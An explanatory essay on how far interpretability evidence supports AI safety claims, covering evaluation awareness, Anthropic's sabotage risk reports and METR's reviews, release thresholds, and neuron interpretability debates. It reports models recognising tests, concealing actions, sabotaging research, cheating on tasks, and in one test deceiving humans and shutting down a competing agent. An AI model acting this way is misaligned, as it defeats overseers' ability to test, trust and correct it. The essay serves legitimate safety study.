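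They recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, and warn that a result of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time. The measure can also be too low, as it was on the blackmail test.

The unit of measurement also matters. In its summary of findings on Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that the model privately considered being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The detailed results count separate conversations within each audit, and 71.3% of those showed no unspoken awareness. By individual turn, only 7.6% showed awareness of any kind, compared with about 0.3% of turns in 465 real coding sessions. At 7.6% per turn, a conversation of four or five independent turns would have about a 29% chance of showing awareness at least once. Awareness was more common in the audits than in real coding sessions by any of these measures, but comparing the 29% with the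 0.3% would exaggerate the difference several times over.

### Why confirmation can be worth having

Agreement between internal and behavioural evidence is most valuable when the two make different mistakes. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of flawed models and an internal test misses 40%. If the misses are independent, only 8% of flawed models get past both. If the internal test catches only flaws that also show in behaviour, 20% still get past both, as if nobody had run it. In general:

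P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.3, about 14% of flawed models pass both tests. An internal test can therefore be worth running even if it is clearly worse than the behavioural ones. Its result may not change the release decision, and so may have no value in the strict sense used in the earlier release example, but it may still give people better grounds for that decision.

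The argument for adding internal evidence is strongest for a model that behaves well only when tested, because all behavioural tests share the weakness that the model may recognise them. If it recognises 100 honeypots, it will probably recognise the next 10,000, so further good results would reveal little more about its behaviour in real use. Internal evidence can fail too, but not necessarily for the same reason, provided the model doesn't control its activations as well as it controls its words.

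Research sabotage was such a case for Sonnet 4.5. The model remarked on the test in all 50 trials, so its perfect record was very weak evidence of how it would act if it thought the situation was real. In the inhibition experiment, it took a few misaligned actions, compared with a rate above 40% for Sonnet 4. The experiment was well worth doing even though it supported the favourable conclusion Anthropic had already reached.

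### How independence gets lost

The researchers examined the two cover-up transcripts because they already knew what the model had done, and they found features for concealment. That result can help explain a cover-up, but it can't show that the features could be used to detect one nobody had noticed. To show that, the researchers would need to know how often the same features are active when nothing is wrong.

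Choosing features or deciding what they mean once the outcome is known causes a similar problem. Anthropic's SAE for Sonnet 4.5 has feature numbers above one million, which suggests a very large dictionary. If 1,000 features are active somewhere in a transcript, and one in 200 has a label that could suggest dishonesty, about five will look suspicious by chance. Researchers who know how the transcript ends can easily pick those five. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, some of the inhibited features came from passages in which the model had said it was being tested, so it unsurprisingly said this less often when they were inhibited. The misaligned actions are better evidence, because the researchers hadn't selected the features for producing them.

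The tools can also share a source of error. A honeypot's clumsy wording might both activate a "fake" feature and prompt a remark about testing. Claude models wrote many of the feature labels, graded the behaviour and judged the NLA explanations, so a blind spot in Claude could affect several results at once. Low correlation between two tools doesn't prove that they are usefully independent either. For Mythos Preview, a probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the NLA, but Anthropic described the probe as noisy, which could explain the weak agreement. Anthropic then presented four examples that both tools had flagged. The overlap makes those examples more credible but doesn't show how often either tool is wrong.

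Researchers should count disagreements between methods as evidence, just as they count agreements. When an SAE and an NLA both point to a grader, researchers treat this as support. But if they attribute it to a flaw in the SAE whenever it finds nothing, a positive result from the SAE is weaker evidence than it seems, because no SAE result could have counted against the conclusion.

Anthropic avoided some of these problems when it monitored training transcripts by starting mainly from a fixed list of concepts and a set threshold. Researchers could study the cover-ups in a similar way. They could collect a few hundred coding sessions in which the model removed temporary files for ordinary reasons, mix in the known cases, and have someone who doesn't know which is which count how often the concealment features are active. If the features are active in half of the ordinary sessions, their activity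 in the cover-ups is weak evidence that the model meant to deceive.

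## How much weight internal evidence carries in release and risk arguments

Findings that confirm behavioural results often reappear in a developer's public argument that a model is safe enough to use, alongside test scores, monitoring data and experience with earlier models. A reader can judge how much the interpretability findings contribute with a deletion test, which means crossing out every passage that depends on activations or weights and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

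To see how much weight internal evidence carries in a release or risk argument, a reader can delete it and check whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion may follow just as well, follow only in weaker words, or fail. The supporting claims need the same test, because a rating such as "very low" covers a range of probabilities. Deleting evidence can triple the estimated risk without changing the rating.

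How much an argument relies on a finding is different from how much the opposite finding would damage it. Discovering a hidden goal would defeat a developer's argument, but if the tool misses most hidden goals, removing a result that found none would barely weaken the argument.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it came out differently or proved wrong.

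### The pilot report of October 2025

Anthropic (2025) wrote its pilot report as practice for arguments that its safety policy might later require. The report covered sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible.

Internal evidence carries almost no weight in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic writes that it did not use tools based on the model's internals "in any significant way". It relied instead on the model's unreliability at long tasks, its similarity to earlier models, monitoring and security measures, and a behavioural audit. The audit used well over a dozen kinds of test and found little sign of consistent dangerous goals.

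Anthropic says that without experience of similar models, it would have hoped to rely more on internal evidence to rule out that Opus 4 was hiding its abilities. It also expected interpretability tools to give firmer assurance in future that models weren't deliberately undermining their evaluations.

METR agreed with the rating, but its main objection was that Opus 4 might recognise a test or pursue a misaligned goal without revealing this in its written reasoning, since training could have taught it to leave such thoughts out. METR recommended, among other things, testing whether a model can tell evaluations from real use and trying Anthropic's monitors on deliberately misaligned models. It didn't mention activations in its recommendations, although they are an obvious place to look for unwritten reasoning.

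One of METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. METR asked how much training had pushed the model to make its written reasoning look acceptable. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible, then investigated further and found that it might not have been. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that the exercise supported changes to training meant to make later models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Both organisations describe what happened, so the public evidence of influence is better here than for the language-switching finding.

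### The Opus 4.6 report of February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 reaches the same rating as the pilot, but internal evidence now appears in several places. The claims in the table are about dangerous goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations.

| Internal evidence | Claim it supports | Other support | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is "further reassured" by limited work on the internals of models such as Opus 4.5 | Current training is unlikely to produce such goals | Experience with earlier models, training incentives, the difficulty of producing such goals on purpose | Unchanged |
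| "Interpretability investigations" were part of the alignment assessment | The assessment found no evidence of such goals | Simulated scenarios, pilot use, outside testing | Slightly weaker |
| Steering against test awareness in "most of our load-bearing evaluations" | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | More realistic tests, data from training and real use | Weaker |
| An open-ended investigation that was "likely, though not certain" to catch such goals | The same | The model's occasional errors, tests of its ability to sabotage, audits of deliberately misaligned models | Weaker |

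Removing the internal evidence weakens Anthropic's case most where it argues that the model couldn't have hidden its goals. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness as the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. Several of its remedies made the tests more realistic, for instance by giving the model the actual instructions and tools of Claude Code, while steering acted directly on the model's evaluation awareness. Without the steering evidence, all the behavioural results remain, but readers have less reason to believe that they would hold outside a test. Anthropic doesn't say in that passage how much the results changed under steering, so it is hard to know how reassuring the comparison should be.

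The investigation took interpretability researchers several person-weeks. Suppose all the other evidence leaves a 2% chance that the model has a dangerous, consistent goal. If the investigation would catch 70% of such goals and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it would catch only 12% of the goals that behavioural tests had missed, the chance falls to about 1.8%. Anthropic's "likely" sounds closer to a 70% detection rate than to 12%, but the company gives no measured rate, and "very low" could describe any of these probabilities.

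Anthropic says elsewhere that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough for a definitive assessment, and compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out deception in people. It also doesn't expect the investigation to have caught misalignment that appears only in situations the researchers didn't study.

The overall rating would probably stay the same without the interpretability evidence. Anthropic says that, for most routes to catastrophe, its argument relies on its expectations before training, its alignment findings, its safeguards and the limits of the model's capabilities. Interpretability is one part of the alignment findings. The pilot also reached the same rating without interpretability evidence, though for a less capable model.

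Anthropic considers eight routes to harm, and its argument has less support for some than for others. For three of them, it counts the model's lack of harmful inclinations as strong protection: doing deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging government decisions. For poor safety research, the only other protection it lists is monitoring, which it rates as weak. Doubts about whether the alignment assessment could catch a model hiding its goals therefore weaken that part of the case most.

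### What METR made of the Opus 4.6 evidence

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the same weakness. The reviewers, who had the unredacted text, agreed that the overall risk was very low. But they only "mostly" agreed about the same three routes, because the arguments about them relied on the alignment assessment. They rated the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals "Uncertain", the lowest rating they gave any of the four main claims.

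Their reason was evaluation awareness. They expected models to recognise artificial scenarios, and thought the evidence was weaker without an in-depth analysis of how often this happened and how it changed behaviour. Steering was supposed to help with this problem, but METR mentions interpretability only when it repeats Anthropic's summary of the assessment, and does not discuss the steering or the open-ended investigation.

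The reviewers may have been silent because they were unconvinced, or because they had more pressing things to write about. Either way, the internal evidence didn't settle the doubt it was best suited to settle. Anthropic's later revisions led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones, none of them about evaluation awareness.

METR's reviewers said they would have been less confident in their conclusion without knowing that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. They also had behavioural evidence of their own against that conclusion. The model cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, and the reviewers suspected that the assessment had missed other misbehaviour of similar severity.

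### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next major change of view doesn't seem to have depended on interpretability. Its August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and raises the misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Besides the incidents in cybersecurity tests, the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, describes a test in which several agents shared a workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. This behavior can be observed without examining the model's activations, so the case for the higher rating holds without interpretability evidence.

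Internal evidence has more room to matter in the argument that the risk is no higher than low. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and divides the support into four parts:

- Experience with earlier models makes such misalignment "unlikely".
- Experiments with training designed to produce misalignment make it "somewhat unlikely".
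- The training that these models actually received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "unlikely given our alignment assessment".

Interpretability fits most naturally in the last of the argument's four parts, which also includes behavioural tests. Removing that whole part would weaken the argument at least as much as removing only its internal evidence. The other three parts would remain, and a cautious reader might then say "unlikely" where Anthropic says "very unlikely". That would be a real loss, because Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

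METR's reviewers ended up relying on something else altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the low rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. On their view, one could delete nearly all the evidence about the models' goals, behavioural as well as internal, and still accept the rating. (The review was relatively lightweight, and its authors worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.)

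Developers won't always be able to cite limited capability to argue that risk is low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold doesn't measure whether a model can hide its goals. Still, a model that does more research with less supervision has more opportunities for sabotage, so its developer will need better evidence about what it is trying to do. If the model also recognises most behavioural tests, much of that evidence may have to come from its internals. This seems the strongest reason to expect internal evidence to carry more weight in later reports.

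### What deletion can miss

The deletion test measures the weight of internal evidence in the public justification, which isn't a record of how anyone made the decision. Anthropic, for example, promised the Opus 4.6 report for shortly after the model's launch, and the version that METR first reviewed is dated 11 February 2026, when the model was already on sale. An interpretability result may have reassured the people making the decision but received only a sentence in the report. It's also possible that none of them mentioned it and someone added the sentence later for completeness.

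Outside reviewers can see some of this unpublished reasoning. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and withdrew several objections after receiving private answers. A member of the public applying the deletion test to the same report could not have known that those answers existed.

Redactions cause a similar problem, but reviewers can say how serious it is. Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, and METR, which had read them, said that they had little influence on its conclusions. The passages are therefore unlikely to have contained a decisive internal finding. In the August report, by contrast, examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated one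 of the other supports for the conclusion. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Readers can use such a disclosure to judge how far to trust a deletion test on the public text.

The hardest cases involve evidence that matters only in combination. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous goal, calls anything below 1% "very low", and has three independent bodies of evidence, each of which divides the odds by four. Together they bring the chance down to about 0.2%. Removing any one of them raises it only to 0.7%, so each looks dispensable, but removing any two raises it to 2.7%, which is no longer "very low".

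The remedy is to remove evidence in groups as well as one piece at a time. In the Opus 4.6 report, the steering and the more realistic tests both address the worry that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. Without the steering, the more realistic tests still address that worry reasonably well, but if both are removed, Anthropic is left with its observations of training and real use, and its admission that evaluation awareness is its biggest challenge.

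Readers may disagree about whether a conclusion still follows without the internal evidence. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, praises Anthropic for indicating roughly how strong each piece of evidence is, but finds "a lot of wiggle room" in how to combine them. To reduce this disagreement, a developer could give one group of reviewers the full argument and another a version without the internal evidence, then compare their risk estimates.

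### System cards and rules for release

A system card needs a slightly different approach because it reports many results without building them all into one argument. The easiest method is to start from the sentence that announces a decision and trace its support backwards. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic puts its main interpretability findings in the alignment sections, but one of the closest decisions was about whether the model was capable of doing AI research autonomously enough to need stronger safeguards.

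One of Anthropic's tests treated making a piece of code run 300 times faster as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 made the code run 427 times faster with a new set-up, but Anthropic still concluded that the model hadn't reached the overall threshold. It relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 staff thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

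That account doesn't rely on any internal finding, so removing the internal findings would not change it. The episode also shows that a published threshold may not be binding, since the model passed it on one test but the decision went against that result because of other evidence.

Google and Anthropic have rules that tie an activation reading to an action in their misuse probes, but these rules apply to single requests. OpenAI's account of when it pauses training runs mentions no such rule. The closest the Opus 4.6 report comes to a rule for releases is its statement that a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts "could lead us to take remedial action", such as removing the model from important uses. METR complained that Anthropic never says what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count against its claim that the model has no dangerous goals.

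Anthropic's general safety policy leaves this open too. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the policy's design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument", with points at which senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto big advances. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, thezvi reads it as a plan, not a set of commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the new version abandons earlier promises to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

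### A threshold for an internal test

A stated threshold would have to name the test, the result that counts as a failure, what happens next and who can override it, all before anyone runs the test. For the steering experiments, a company might publish something like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Test | Steer the model away from test awareness along five directions chosen in advance, on 300 new research-sabotage prompts for each |
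| Strength of steering | The strongest that leaves the model's coding score within two points of normal |
| Failure | Any misaligned action |
| First response | Staff read the transcript and repeat the test on new prompts, with random directions for comparison |
| Second response | If the model fails again, and does worse than under random steering, the company holds the release |
| Override | A named officer may release the model anyway, but has to publish the reasons |

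The number of prompts needed depends on the rate of misbehaviour that the company wants to rule out. If a model misbehaves on a share p of prompts, the chance that it gets through n independent prompts without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/p, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean prompts. Anthropic used 50 prompts to test Sonnet 4.5 for research sabotage, and even no misbehaviour on any of them would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

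A strict rule will also fail models that are nearly sound. A model that takes a misaligned action on one prompt in a thousand would fail about 26% of the time in each direction. Over five directions, it would fail at least once about 78% of the time if the results were independent. This is why the first failure in the example leads only to a closer look. A company that wanted fewer false alarms could allow one or two misaligned actions, but it would then need more prompts to rule out the same rate.

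Amodei's point about flexibility has some merit here. Researchers have to find new directions for each new model, and a limit that was sensible for one may be of little use for the next. Staff who want to ship on time would also have a reason to choose steering directions that do nothing, since the model would then behave just as it did in the ordinary test. The rule could require evidence that each direction reduces signs of test awareness, but that evidence would come from the same imperfect tools.

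These problems are a reason not to let an internal test decide a release alone. They are a much weaker objection to a rule that a bad result triggers a delay and a written explanation. Under such a rule, a false alarm would delay the release by a few days, and outsiders could check afterwards whether an internal finding had affected the decision.

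## Case studies chosen to illustrate known behaviour

Researchers rarely commit in advance to which examples they will include in a paper. They try a method on many prompts and publish the ones that gave a clear picture. This is a sensible way to teach the method, but the examples can't show how often it works.

The fifth check is to ask how the researchers picked an example, how many candidates they picked it from, and whether they tested it afterwards. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports all three unusually openly, so it is a good paper to practise on. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, names state capitals, adds numbers and finishes rhyming couplets, among other things. Anyone who used the model could already see it do these things. The case studies are illustrative because they show how this known behaviour may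 come about.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The paper's main tool is the attribution graph, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. To build one, they first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the parts of the model that process information at each word. Its units are features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but each reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

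A model that runs on these features is only a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer test model, the best copy predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, on prompts where the original's prediction was correct but not very confident.

To study a single prompt, the researchers patch the copy until its output matches exactly. They take the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, from the original model, and add an error term wherever the copy falls short. The match is therefore no evidence that the copy reaches its answer in the same way as the original. In the patched copy, the contribution of one feature to another is:

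A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activity of the source feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to the target feature t on this prompt. The target's total input is the sum of these contributions. In an invented example, a "rabbit" feature receives 1.0 from features for words that rhyme with "it", 0.6 from features for carrots and −0.2 from error terms, for a total of 1.4. Nobody can interpret the contribution from the error terms.

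The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of connections. An algorithm removes the least influential features, which typically cuts the total number of features tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds usually remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand, name the groups and draw a simple diagram. Lindsey and colleagues call these diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word and not another, which seems to be a crucial step in the paper's own example about antonyms.

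The graph describes the copy, so the researchers have to test it on the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't rename a feature to suit the result. They had more freedom over the strength of an intervention, and in the antonym example they had to set features to six times their natural activity. Some agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the technique holds the earlier layers at values that fit the graph. They sensibly give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

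### Planning a rhyme

In one case study, researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and then looking for a last word that rhymed and made sense.

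Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write towards "habit" instead. The word "like" also depended partly on the planned ending, since the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. The researchers then suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the ending when they did it at the line break but had no effect at any other word. That is a useful control, because an intervention that merely disrupted the model would probably have had an effect at other words too.

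The researchers then tested the idea on a random sample of 25 poems. They injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words on every poem, 70% is 35 of 50 cases, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The paper prints eight of the altered lines as successes, but one ends in "hare", so the count may include near misses.

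The 70% figure shows how often the model writes towards a word that the researchers planted, not how often it plans one by itself. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half of the poems, which is a better guide to how often the model plans by itself. In the other half, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word it planned.

### What a chosen example can show

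Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found the share hard to quantify. They describe the paper's examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even these examples explain only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

Defenders of the approach compare it to microscopy. A microscope is valuable because of the discoveries it makes possible, and they think qualitative investigations are likewise the best way to judge an interpretability method. The field is still looking for the right basic concepts, so a precise score could easily measure the wrong thing.

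The rhyme experiments are a good argument for doing interpretability work, because the results contradicted the researchers' expectations and they couldn't have learned why from a benchmark score. They are a weaker argument for trusting any particular picture of a model's internals. Percival Lowell had an excellent telescope and still drew canals on Mars that don't exist. People trust microscopes because different observers with different instruments keep seeing the same cells.

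One sound example is enough to show that something can happen. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model describes adding the ones and carrying the 1. This shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but we'd need many more cases to know how often it does.

An example can also suggest what to measure. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent parts of the graphs were active for all three prompts. They then translated paragraphs on many topics and counted how many features each translation shared with the original. The translations shared many more features in the middle layers than unrelated paragraphs did, so the evidence for features shared across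 languages no longer depends much on whether "small" was a lucky choice.

Chosen examples are also useful for teaching. The couplet shows people who will never read the formula for a connection what planning inside a model might look like. This is worthwhile even if nobody uses it to make a decision about Claude.

### Ten examples from 40 prompts or from 200

Suppose one method correctly explains 25% of prompts and never misleads, so its makers need about 40 prompts to collect ten good examples. Another method explains nothing but produces a convincing false story on 5% of prompts, so its makers need about 200 prompts to collect ten convincing examples. Both papers then print ten clear diagrams with plausible labels, and a reader who sees only the diagrams can't tell which method works. Trying 200 prompts was once a serious obstacle, but AI agents can now do much of the work.

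A single striking example is even weaker evidence. In 50 tries, the useless method would produce at least one about 92% of the time.

Most real methods probably produce both true explanations and convincing false ones. If a method gives a true explanation on 25% of prompts and a convincing false one on 5%, one in six of its convincing explanations is false. Testing them afterwards can greatly reduce that share. Suppose 90% of the true explanations pass an intervention test and only 20% of the false ones do. Out of 200 prompts, 45 true explanations and 2 false ones would pass, so about 4% of those remaining would be false.

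Researchers have to decide how to run a steering test before seeing the result. If they try five steering strengths and report the one that worked best, a false explanation with a 20% chance of passing each time will pass at least once about 67% of the time, assuming the tries are independent. It therefore matters whether they chose the strength using the same example they publish.

### The same couplet with a new method

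In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the carrot and rabbit example, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, to introduce natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The choice makes sense as a check on a new method because readers already had an idea of what it ought to find.

The NLA explanation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They turned the edit into a steering direction, as in their odd-number experiment, and applied it at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

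The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't present the method as better than other kinds of steering. They wanted to show that an NLA explanation can be causally related to what the model writes, and succeeding about half the time is enough to show that.

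The 50% is not a success rate for NLAs, and it isn't comparable with the earlier 70%, which came from 25 poems and a different model. The couplet had also been public for more than ten months when Opus 4.6 came out, so the model may have seen it in training, in which case "rabbit" at the line break could partly be a memory of a famous example. The paper's other case studies, including the language switching, better show how NLAs perform on problems nobody had already solved, though the researchers chose those too.

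### The neuron for cats and cars

A chosen example can also mislead researchers by appearing to show that something is impossible. InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model from 2014, contains a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It became a standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts with a tool such as an SAE before they can study the network.

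In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and had helped to popularise the old view, looked again at the images that activated the neuron and saw that they shared a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes inhibit it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

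Cammarata makes a similar complaint about another famous example from the same model, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. It was the only such circuit he and his colleagues published, and the only one he ever saw. Because he found it himself, this is a remarkable admission of how few cases lay behind an influential idea. The evidence for superposition was never limited to these two examples, though. He acknowledges that in a 2023 study of a tiny language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

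Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The risk is that a patient researcher can connect almost any two things in a few steps, so his best examples are the ones that lead to something checkable. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes him describing a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to apparently random strings in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

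### What "one main job" means

Besides giving examples in the essay, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative ends of a neuron's activity) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

The 90% figure and the pictures support each other less than they seem to. The cat-and-car neuron comes from an image model, so it isn't one of the audited neurons. Its V shape makes the 90% figure easier to believe but isn't evidence for it.

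Several other percentages circulated with the essay, and they measure different things:

| Figure | Meaning | Model and sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure of a 2023 OpenAI project | GPT-2 XL |
| About 70% | Neurons with one main meaning | GPT-2 XL, random sample of 500 |
| About 90% | Poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits |
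| About 97% | Cases that aren't arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations | Small sets that Cammarata examined closely |

The 70% figure comes from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. It allows a fairer comparison with 2023 than the 90% figure does, because it concerns the same model. As thezvi points out, going from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like improvement. With a random sample of 500, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it.

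Counting poles also makes a network look tidier than counting neurons. A neuron whose positive end detects ships and whose negative end detects tax law has two clean poles, but most people would say the neuron detects two different things. Counting poles may be a good way to study neurons, since a researcher can look at one end at a time, but a newspaper reader won't realize that the 90% refers to poles.

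Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times also reports a concern that explaining part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with others.

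To his credit, Cammarata anticipates much of this. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says in a note that the figure varies with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing. He didn't think a single score was important, but when he took it out, early reviewers "felt unanchored without even a rough number", so he put it back to help readers. The figure then spread more widely than the note.

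Reactions to the essay were divided. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history, while a commentator observed that interpretability researchers were mostly calling it fine. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. That would be a commercial influence rather than an influence on a decision about a model.

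### Tests that followed the essay

On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and reports that a majority of neurons have either one mode of operation or one that matters far more than the rest. This claim is more cautious than the 90% figure, and the paper acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

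Its tests are also harder to pass with a good story. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers checked what the descriptions could predict:

- Given a description, another model could tell whether a passage would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy. The comparison was with random text, though, and it isn't hard to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one.
- Activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. This covered only strong activations.
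- Using the descriptions, the agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most persuasive test of a description, because a label that only summarised old examples would be unlikely to produce a new record.

The researchers also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, which raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. This supports their decision to focus on strong activations, although a small average increase can hide large effects on rare inputs.

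Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had independently reached related conclusions earlier in the year. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that a model's computation could be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features, and they developed a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The paper's example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output. Nanda's objection matters because the definition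 can determine the count before any sampling is done.

Ordinary text may also be a poor test of a description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field set out partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on a random sample of web pages might fail in those situations.

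### Making an example more informative

The easiest remedy is to state how many prompts were tried, which takes one sentence: "We tried 40 prompts, ten gave a clear graph, and we print the clearest three." Lindsey and colleagues give most of this information when they report that their method gave satisfying insight on "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and few readers will find their rhyming example less convincing because of it.

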